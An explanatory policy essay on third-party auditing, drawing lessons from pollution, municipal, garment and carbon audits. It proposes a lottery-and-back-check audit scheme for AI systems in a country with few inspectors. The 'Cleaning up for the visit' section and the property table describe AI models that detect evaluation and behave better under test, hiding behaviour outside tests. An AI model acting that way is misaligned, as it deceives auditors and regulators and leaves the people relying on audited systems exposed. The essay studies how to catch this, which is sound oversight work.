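Of the cases in the table, only the Gujarat experiment and APTECA had an outside body routinely repeat measurements, and in both the measurements became more accurate. Research money funded both, and people who helped run them also helped evaluate them.

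### How good the evidence is

The Gujarat experiment is the only randomised trial among these cases. It is strong evidence that a package of four changes worked in one industry-heavy state over two years.

The statistical studies are much broader. Some follow a reform that reached different places at different times, as in Italy, and others look for patterns across thousands of audits, as in the work on Chinese accounts and garment factories. Their common weakness is that researchers seldom know the truth about the audited party. They count violations or modified opinions, then have to work out whether a higher count means a stricter auditor or a worse company.

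The figures on Kenyan mills and Bangladeshi audit codes are before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence because something else has usually changed too. In Bangladesh, though, the jump was so large and sudden that the new codes are the most likely cause.

Much of the remaining evidence is opinion, including the Turkish surveys and most of what New York's auditors say about their own trade. Rana Plaza shows that an audit can leave out the fault that kills people, but not how often this happens. Disasters and scandals also attract researchers, while a scheme that works may go unstudied, so the table probably makes third-party audits look somewhat worse than they are.

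The evidence for AI is thinner still. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) draws on a decade of work in Latin America, Africa and Asia by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. It reports that every system Eticas examined had room for improvement and every engagement produced concrete recommendations. These are auditors' accounts of their own work, and they don't show how many clients followed the recommendations.

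### When free choice makes auditors lenient

Auditors tend to be lenient when those they audit can freely choose and replace them. The best evidence is from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported fewer breaches at plants that had hired them than at plants assigned to them at random. The research on Chinese and American company accounts fits this, as does the finding that food firms tended to choose certifiers known to be lenient.

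New York is an exception. Employers there choose and pay their auditors, yet many published audits contain poor impact ratios, which are not against the rules. Auditors seem to be lenient only when the client can replace them and a bad result would hurt the client. Garment factories could seldom choose their auditor, which fits the finding that it made only a modest difference whether the factory paid.

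If a company picks a friendly auditor for its AI product, the audit may still work when it only informs a buyer, but probably not when it decides whether the product can be sold.

### What lots achieve alone

Before Italy's reform, town councils appointed the accountants who checked their budgets, and reappointed 57 per cent of them. The reform required auditors to be drawn at random from a regional list whenever a three-year term ended. Terms ended at different times for reasons unrelated to a town's finances, so researchers could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one.

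Two studies did this and got opposite results. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that towns' reported surpluses fell and more towns showed signs of financial distress. They concluded that the old auditors had let councils make their accounts look better than they were. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that surpluses rose by 8 per cent, debt repayments by 9 per cent and revenue from the local property tax by over 20 per cent. She concluded that independent auditors had pushed mayors to collect taxes they had previously neglected.

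Both explanations are plausible, and both papers treat their result as a success for random assignment, although one found worse accounts and the other better ones. The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison towns. Barone and colleagues included towns in self-governing regions as controls, while Vannutelli left those regions out because they set their own fiscal rules. Neither study had an independent measurement of each town's true finances, comparable to the engineering colleges' readings in Gujarat.

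Barone and colleagues did have an indirect check, based on Benford's law. In many sets of genuine figures, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is about

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so roughly 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Invented figures often depart from this pattern. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to it, while the country as a whole showed no change. Vannutelli also found the largest effects where the risk of capture had been highest, for instance where an earlier auditor had lived in the town. Random assignment probably does something, then, mainly in places where auditors and clients had grown close.

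Gujarat's permanent scheme is less encouraging. In 2022 CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, when the pollution board was already assigning the auditors. Air readings in the reports did not match the board's own inspection data or the readings from automatic monitors at the plants. Emissions change from day to day, which may explain some of the mismatch. On-site back-checks soon after each audit could have helped distinguish this variation from inaccurate reporting, but in 2019 the board had still not started any.

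The lottery survived and the back-checks didn't, probably because the lottery needs less staff time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a longer report on the experiment, that the board could draw the lots in Microsoft Excel. Back-checks need engineers in the field, and the state government abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. A government with few inspectors will tend to keep the part of a reform that needs fewer staff, and the evidence for that part alone is weak.

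### Honest auditors who get it wrong

Rules on how auditors are chosen and paid do not make them competent. Only six of the 26 reports that CAG reviewed calculated a plant's total load of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong because the auditors had not converted gas readings from parts per million to milligrams per cubic metre. A reading of 100 parts per million of sulphur dioxide is about 286 milligrams per cubic metre, so skipping the conversion would understate the load by nearly two-thirds. These errors seem unintentional, since an auditor who wanted to help a plant could have written down a lower reading.

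A test with a known answer finds such errors more directly than a lottery or a fine does. It can also be used in many countries. After the poor first results in Kenya, the organisers of APTECA's sample tests worked with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to extend them to other countries. According to APTECA, over 200 laboratories in 62 countries had taken part by 2018.

### Someone has to act

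When Gujarat's board doubled its inspections at some plants, it cited those plants more than twice as often, an average of 0.35 times each against 0.15 for the others. Better information led the board to send more warning letters, but it cut off power or water almost equally often in both groups, and pollution did not fall significantly.

The party that acts on safety problems can be private. Anner (2018) credits much of the Bangladesh Accord's success to the binding contract that obliges brands to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. Inspections could also take effect faster than cancelled orders. *Bangladesh blowback* (Brown 2014) reported that a dozen unsound factories had temporarily evacuated by June 2014. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, state inspectors lagged far behind on repairs at factories outside the Accord, though the group was then arguing against handing the Accord's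 work to them.

Private parties enforce rules only where they have an interest in doing so. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the Accord and a parallel programme, the Alliance, together covered only about 63 per cent of workers in Bangladesh's export factories.

Audits of AI systems have already had both outcomes. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system, which the law allowed to search only for fugitives. The examiners found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional in 2022. Elsewhere in Latin America, Eticas audited a national system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report was never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years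 later without naming the country.

### A reading and a limit

Gujarat's reform depended on being able to count false passes. That was possible only because another engineer could measure the soot again at the same chimney and the law limited how much the chimney could emit.

An AI system's error rate is harder to repeat than it looks. Suppose a triage tool really does miss 10 per cent of seriously ill infants, and two honest auditors each test it on a different set of 100 such infants. The standard deviation of each result is

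√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points, so one auditor could easily report 7 per cent and the other 13. A regulator could not tell from this whether either had cheated. If the second auditor reruns the first one's cases on the same version of the software, the two figures should almost agree, and an invented figure will stand out.

The mix of patients matters as much as the number. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found performance claims that no longer held once they accounted for how common the predicted condition was. In an invented example, a tool correctly marks 94 per cent of seriously ill patients as urgent and 94 per cent of healthy ones as not urgent. In a hospital sample where half the patients are seriously ill, 94 per cent of those it marks urgent really are. In a rural clinic where 20 patients in 1,000 are seriously ill, it marks 19 of them urgent along with 59 healthy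 people, so only about a quarter of its urgent cases are real. The developer's 94 per cent figure would be accurate but almost no use to the clinic, where nurses would soon start to ignore the tool.

Many of the things auditors can measure have no set limit. American regulators have a rule of thumb for selection rates, but few laws state how many ill infants a triage tool may miss, and without a limit a pass cannot be false. A ministry can write its own limit into a contract, but it can't do much if the audit measures the wrong thing. If a score detects poverty instead of what it is meant to detect, a second auditor who repeats the test will get the same result.

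### Too few auditors for a lottery

Assigning auditors by lottery works when there are many competent auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the experiment needed, and in Italy almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after the reform. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia in ten years. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa. The British government, by contrast, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024, 84 of them specialists.

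If a country has three audit firms and assigns them at random, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the firm it prefers. Back-checks would be a bigger problem, because a firm that checks a rival's work this year knows the rival may check its own work next year, and both gain if neither looks very hard.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors are scarce because funding is lacking, and that they appear when somebody requires audits and pays for them. Galdon Clavell's auditing firm, Eticas, would gain from such a requirement, but the older cases support the argument. Nigeria went from 138 licensed data auditors to 306 in three years. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about product safety, where testing laboratories multiplied once regulators and retailers demanded tests.

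Adding auditors is easier than finding qualified ones, though. Italy's new auditors were already experienced accountants, and there is no comparable reserve of AI auditors. A regulator would also struggle to choose whom to put on its list. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that people judge AI evaluators mostly informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be.

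### Cleaning up for the visit

Factory managers tidy up before an announced audit, and some advanced models can now detect when they may be under test. This is harder to catch in AI. A plant that runs its filters only during the auditor's visit, to save on electricity, will be caught by an unannounced back-check ten days later. A model that behaves better under test has no such expense and does so every time, including in a back-check that resembles the audit. The two flattering results then agree, which makes the audit report look reliable. Back-checks of AI models therefore have to use disguised cases or records of real use.

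### Developers who can leave

A textile mill in Surat can't move its dye works to avoid an audit, but a foreign software company can stop selling to a small country. If a developer makes US$30,000 a year from a ministry's contract and an audit would cost it US$40,000, it will withdraw even if its product is excellent. In a country with ten times as many clinics, the same developer would make US$300,000 and stay. An audit rule copied from a large market may therefore leave a small one with fewer products, or with only those whose sellers ignore the rule.

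The threat of companies leaving is easy to exaggerate. It is weakest for local developers, and a ministry running an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need the model's maker to stay. Foreign companies are also not always the obstacle to an audit. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system used by the state government of Telangana, India, but could not get access to it and published its method instead.

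### Cheap reruns and planted faults

The largest advantage of auditing AI rather than chimneys is that repeating a test costs less. In Gujarat, repeating one audit visit in five added about US$180 per plant each year, so repeating every visit would have added about US$900. Rerunning a triage test on the same stored cases costs very little, so a regulator could do it for every audit.

That helps to make up for the difficulty of proving a false pass. If a back-check exposes a lie only 40 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, lying stops being profitable once the regulator back-checks more than half of the reports. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, lying would be very profitable. A government that could never afford to send engineers to half its factories might well be able to afford to rerun half its AI audits, provided it holds the records and can still use the version of the system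 that was tested.

Auditors can do much of the testing remotely. Researchers in India tested commercial face and speech recognition services through their customer interfaces and found that services that performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. In Argentina, a university laboratory used published documents to audit a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta. It reconstructed the system's method and found that the training data was contaminated.

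AI also makes it practical to test auditors by planting faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues discuss the economist David Rahman's proposal for keeping monitors honest, in which the employer secretly puts an extra US$20 in the till to see whether the cashier reports it. The equivalent for Gujarat's pollution auditors would have been to ask some factories to pollute more and see whether the auditors reported it, but Duflo and colleagues thought this might be impractical. With AI, a regulator could give an auditor a copy of the triage tool altered to send home every fifth ill infant, and see whether the report mentions it. This would test both honesty and competence, although the regulator would need a copy it could alter, or a way to change the answers before the auditor sees them.

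### Which AI properties resemble a soot reading

Whether the older lessons apply depends on what the auditor measures. The table orders properties from most to least like a soot reading.

| Property of the AI system | Can someone repeat the measurement? | Is there a limit? | Nearest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on a fixed set of past cases | Yes, on the same version | If the contract sets one | Soot from a chimney |
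| Selection rates across groups | Yes, if the data record the groups | A rule of thumb in the United States | Soot from a chimney |
| Company's procedures and records | Yes, by reading the same documents | Standards exist for procedures | Nigeria's data returns |
| Errors in everyday use | Only by following real cases for months | Rarely | Aflatoxin in a truckload of maize |
| Resistance to deliberate misuse | Partly, as results depend on the tester's skill | Rarely | Locked exits that open for the inspector |
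| Whether the system predicts the right thing | No, it takes expert judgement | No | The structure that Rana Plaza's audits left out |
| Hidden behaviour that appears only outside tests | Not reliably | No | Strength of a building in an earthquake |

The properties in the top two rows are similar enough to pollution that Gujarat's whole package could apply to them: assigning auditors by lot, paying them from a central pool and back-checking their work. These properties also include much of what a health ministry most needs to know about a triage tool. Procedures are easy to re-check, but checking them reveals little about whether the product works.

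Further down the table, a back-check loses its power because the second auditor has no firm reading to compare with the first. Assigning auditors and paying them independently may still help, since an auditor with no reason to please the client is more likely to mention doubts the client would not welcome. But nobody could measure the improvement as the economists did in Gujarat, and a developer could always dispute the method behind a bad report.

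Building inspection is a better guide than pollution auditing to checking AI models for hidden behaviour, because nobody can stage an earthquake to find out whether an inspector told the truth. Turkey sends inspectors to the site while the builders are pouring the concrete, and holds the inspection firm liable for years afterwards. To inspect a model in the same way, an auditor would need to see its training as well as the finished product. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give auditors non-public access typically do so by individual contract, and the public rarely sees the terms.

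## An AI audit scheme for a country with few inspectors

A regulator with few staff can decide who tests the AI systems that its country's hospitals, banks and police use, even though it cannot observe a foreign company training a model. Writers on AI auditing disagree about who should do this testing.

### Who should do the auditing

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues argue for private auditors because they think government agencies lack the scale and expertise to inspect AI themselves. They want a professional body to accredit the auditors and an oversight board to set and enforce rules for them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. They also cite a study which found that that board's inspections improved audits by driving poor auditors out of the market.

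But accreditation alone is a weak safeguard. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes research on carbon-offset projects already flagged for overstating their credits. Two-thirds of the accredited auditors who had worked on these projects missed the flaws. The figure probably exaggerates how often carbon auditors fail, because the sample excludes projects that auditors stopped. Verra, which runs the largest programme involved, replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that its staff review every audit and that it began scoring auditors' performance in 2024, but the flagged projects had presumably passed a staff review too.

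Others would give the most sensitive work to the state. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine industries, nearly all in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could hurt many outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They are closely involved in auditing aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, but leave radio devices mostly to private testers. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests that concern national security or require access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit procedures and run tests that require only the system's answers.

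A public body has no clients to please and can keep secrets, but it needs a large staff. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public oversight staff in American aviation and estimate that overseeing advanced AI would take hundreds in a large jurisdiction. They describe how industries divide the work but don't measure which arrangement catches more faults.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, worry more about who keeps the rules up to date. ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained image features in less than a year, so a standard written for the original version would soon have been useless. They propose a permanent board on which companies, auditors, regulators and the public keep revising the rules. Somebody has to do this work, because, as Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*,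 nobody knows whether a system should pass at 50 per cent, 80 or 81. But Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and powers to a coalition that includes the AI companies, and they concede that the board would not solve capture by itself.

Faveri and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom among the organisations that train and certify AI auditors, because customers may prefer the cheapest and quickest certificate. They want governments to set a minimum standard. That was a prediction in 2024, but demand for auditors has since far exceeded supply. Illinois's law describes a profession that doesn't exist, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). California's governor signed laws in September that create a framework for verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs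 legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Even Avani Desai, who heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits, treats the question of who audits the auditors as a loophole in the White House's AI accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a model in which licensed verifiers compete for developers, who opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates a conflict of interest. In China, strict auditors lost market share when companies could choose their auditors. But in a small country, a strict entry requirement may exclude the only local auditors.

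The cheapest option is to rely on assessments done abroad or shared with neighbours. Richer countries also use makeshift arrangements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or similar body, but none of these had enforcement powers. A small country that lets others test general-purpose models but keeps the power to act at home would not be unusual.

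However, foreign tests don't cover local patients. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 68 per cent of the men it flagged and only 39 per cent of the women. The auditors needed 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil to find this difference.

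A country with few inspectors can combine these positions. Private firms test the AI systems, a small public regulator tests the firms and acts on the results, and evaluators abroad test the general models the systems are built on.

### A scheme for sixty systems

Imagine a country with 60 AI systems whose mistakes could seriously hurt someone. Public bodies use 40 of them for triage, welfare, exam marking and policing. Banks and private hospitals use the other 20. Six accredited firms can audit the systems. The regulator is a unit of eight people inside the data protection authority.

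The scheme starts with a public register. Anyone who uses one of these systems must enter in it the system's maker, version, purpose and latest audit. The treasury pays for such software only if the invoice has a valid register number, and the central bank makes registration a condition of a banking licence. Officials can enforce both rules from a desk, as Bangladeshi tax officials can with audit codes. A ministry could still hide an AI tool inside a larger IT contract, so someone has to read a sample of those contracts each year.

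Once a year, the regulator publishes numbered lists of systems and firms and assigns ten systems to each firm by a published formula. The formula starts from the next national lottery result, so anyone can repeat the draw and check the assignments. A firm cannot receive a system that it audited last year, or one whose maker or user it has advised in the past two years. The regulator also names the lead auditor, because Chinese companies got friendlier audit partners without changing firms. The lead auditor signs the report, a practice that Brundage and colleagues note has improved results in financial auditing.

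Organisations that use the systems pay into a central pool in proportion to what they spend on them. Each audit firm receives the same flat fee from the pool, two-thirds on delivery and the rest once the regulator has confirmed the figures. After a few years of back-checks, the regulator could vary the last third by accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did. Each firm must also pass a yearly proficiency test on software with planted faults. A certificate from a training company does not replace the test, so firms gain little by looking for an easy one.

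The regulator collects test cases from the country's own hospitals and offices, keeps them, and seals the outcomes until the system has answered. Developers do not have to hand over their code. In the American government's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their models through a special interface, according to *Outsider Oversight*. The purchase contract should forbid the developer from keeping the test cases or training on them without consent, a commitment that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

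Auditors register their test plan and pass mark before they see any results. Medicine has good evidence for registering plans in advance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent after this became compulsory.

The result then goes on the register as a single page, which should show how the system performs at the threshold officials use. The makers of the Latin American child-welfare system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited reported a score of 0.94 for how well it ranked children by risk, but at the threshold officials used, it detected only 73 per cent of the children who were later separated from their families. A page that gave only the 0.94 would be accurate but misleading. The page should also list faults that the developer repaired during the audit. Manheim and colleagues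 argue that a firm that expects an audit to catch its dangerous faults has already failed to build a safe system.

An audit lapses when the conditions of the test no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose, and also after a serious accident. Developers might not announce a change, so the regulator sends every system the same 200 cases each month. If the answers shift suddenly, the regulator calls the developer and may ask for a shorter re-audit.

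Most penalties don't require a court ruling. If a system fails its audit, the developer has 60 days to fix it before it loses its register number, which stops payment. A developer that shows auditors a different version from the one on sale loses all public contracts for three years. An audit firm that files a false report is excluded from the draw for three years and forfeits a deposit of US$30,000, under the contract it signed to join the pool. An arbitrator hears any dispute, but the penalty applies in the meantime.

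### How many back-checks are enough

The regulator can rerun the test cases for all 60 audits, which will expose most invented figures. Because it cannot rerun an auditor's visit to a clinic, it also needs back-checks, in which its staff watch nurses use the software and try it on new cases.

Say that one firm does ten audits and falsifies three of them by describing visits that never happened. If the regulator back-checks two of the ten at random, the chance that it misses all three false reports is

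(7 ÷ 10) × (6 ÷ 9) = 0.47

so it picks at least one of them with a probability of 53 per cent. With four back-checks, the probability is

1 − (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 0.83

The last column of the table assumes that a back-check exposes a false report only 70 per cent of the time, and the two-year rows assume that the firm falsifies three reports each year.

| Random back-checks per firm | Chance of catching the firm if back-checks never fail | If they work 70% of the time |
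|---|---|---|
| Two in one year | 53% | 39% |
| Two in each of two years | 78% | 62% |
| Four in one year | 83% | 66% |
| Four in each of two years | 97% | 88% |

Even the 39 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a lazy firm. At invented but plausible prices, the firm charges US$15,000 for an audit and makes US$3,000 in profit. Skipping the clinic visits saves it another US$4,000 per audit, or US$12,000 over three audits. A firm that gets caught loses US$120,000, made up of US$90,000 in profit over three years and its US$30,000 deposit. The expected loss is therefore about US$47,000, nearly four times the saving.

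Bribery is harder to deter. If a developer offers the firm US$50,000 for a single false pass, four back-checks have a 40 per cent chance of covering that report and a 28 per cent chance of exposing it. The firm's expected loss is US$33,600, so it gains by accepting the bribe. The regulator would have to check six of the firm's ten audits for the expected loss to exceed the bribe.

The scheme therefore uses 24 random back-checks, four per firm, plus six that the regulator chooses. Staff can direct those six at valuable contracts, systems that passed narrowly and systems that attract complaints. In Gujarat, inspections that officials targeted cut pollution much more than random ones. At 15 working days each, the 30 back-checks take 450 days, about a quarter of the days eight people work in a year.

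### What it would cost

Published prices suggest that running the tests is cheap. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, at US$5 per million input tokens and US$30 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. If each triage case takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, running 2,000 cases three times costs US$270. At the same prices, testing a model that reasons at length and produces ten times as much output would cost about US$1,900.

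Agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost more to test. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents that act on behalf of patients, estimates a cost of US$1.44 a run for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about US$202 for 141 runs. At that price, 6,000 runs would cost US$8,640. Long tasks on expensive models can cost far more per run. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software benchmark cost more than US$2,200 for the most expensive model.

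If ten of the 60 systems are agents and the other 50 resemble the triage tool, testing them all once costs about US$100,000. The regulator's reruns double that. The staff costs in the budget are invented and based on an assumed 35 working days per audit.

| Yearly item | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|
| 60 audits at 15,000 | 900,000 |
| 20 shorter re-audits at 7,500 | 150,000 |
| Computing for the audits and reruns | 200,000 |
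| 30 back-checks at 5,000 for travel, records and outside clinicians | 150,000 |
| Proficiency tests for six firms at 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Monthly checks for unannounced changes | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** |

This comes to US$25,000 per system. A flat charge of that size would take most of a US$30,000 contract. If organisations spend US$40 million a year on all 60 systems, a levy of 3.75 per cent would raise the same total, and the levy on the US$30,000 contract would be US$1,125. Ministries use most of the systems, so the state pays much of the levy. It also pays the regulator's eight salaries separately, so that the regulator, unlike Nigeria's commission, does not earn more by processing more audits.

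The estimate depends most on what skilled people cost. If scarce data scientists cost twice as much as assumed, the audits alone could approach US$1.8 million. Costs should fall with practice, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that templates and worked examples from each assessment made the next one cheaper.

### Where it could break

Six firms are too few for a good lottery. A developer has a one-in-six chance of drawing the firm it likes best, or one in four if conflicts of interest rule out two others. Adding firms is difficult because sixty audits at 35 days each would keep only about ten people busy. A joint list with two similar neighbouring countries would offer 18 firms and three times as much work, although the auditors might have to travel to wherever the law requires the records to be kept. Either way, rival firms should not back-check each other.

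The regulator running the scheme could also be captured. The lottery formula protects the draw, but an official could leave a politician's software off the register, waste the six chosen back-checks on harmless systems or ignore bad results. To guard against this, a neighbouring country's regulator could do eight of the 24 random back-checks and publish its own findings. Gujarat's board quietly left its on-site checks undone for years, so every system's public page could also have a space for the back-check, where blanks would at least embarrass the regulator. No audit design will help much if the whole government wants clean reports.

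If a developer refuses access, the auditor still gets paid under the scheme, but the system gets no register number. This works for a new triage tool that the ministry can do without, but it works badly for a system that already pays every pension in the country. In that case the regulator would have to wait until the contract comes up for renewal and mark the system "not checked" in the meantime.

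The most serious objection is that audits can create false comfort, which can make them worse than nothing. Suppose that 15 of the 60 systems are unsafe, and that wary nurses and officials now prevent half of the harm but relax and prevent none once a system passes its audit. If audits catch 70 per cent of the unsafe systems, the four or five that pass do as much harm as nine do now, so total harm falls by 40 per cent. If audits catch only a third, the ten that pass do as much harm as 20 would now, and the country is worse off than before. On these assumptions, audits have to catch more than half of the unsafe systems to reduce harm.

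The carbon auditors' record suggests that this isn't a safe assumption. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The best remedy is for people to keep monitoring the software after it passes its audit. The register page should list what the auditor did not test, and clinics should keep recording cases in which a nurse correctly overruled the software.

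### Doing less

A government that finds this scheme too elaborate could rely on liability law instead. LawAI favours compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, because an insurer that misjudges a system loses its own money. The insurer would also do the expert work that the regulator cannot. But this works only if victims sue and win. Parents whose child is sent home by software may never learn that software was involved. If only one injured patient in fifty receives compensation, premiums will reflect only 2 per cent of the harm. Some insurers are also reluctant to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

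Conditions in purchase contracts need no new law and hardly any staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose clauses that require an independent evaluation, set aside money for it and commit the parties in advance to publishing the result. The clauses are mainly for aid agencies and foundations, which pay for much of the AI in poorer countries. About a dozen institutions provide most of the US$350–600 million a year for AI in development, and as far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none requires an independent evaluation. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers do not mention AI.

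In the imaginary country, contract conditions would cover the 40 public systems but not the 20 in banks and private hospitals. A ministry would also choose the auditor for a system it had already announced. But a government that can spare only two officials should probably start with contract conditions. Auditing the ten most dangerous public systems would cost about US$150,000, a tenth of the full scheme's budget, and the two officials could choose the auditors by lot and rerun the figures.

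The government could also ban AI uses that nobody can check, such as a police system whose search logs stay secret, or software that claims to detect lies when there will never be a record of who was lying. A ban needs no auditors, and organisations can't get round it by choosing favourable test data, but someone must still notice when they break it. In the jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers, the named monitors are existing bodies such as courts, police forces and procurement ministries. Police have a conflict of interest when they use the system themselves.

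Bans also do harm when the software would have helped. A clinic with no doctor may be better off with a mediocre triage tool than with none, but a ministry that cannot yet test the tool does not know whether that is true. It can find out without letting the software make decisions. For six months, nurses classify patients as before while the software records how it would have classified them, and the ministry then compares both sets of classifications with what happened to the patients.
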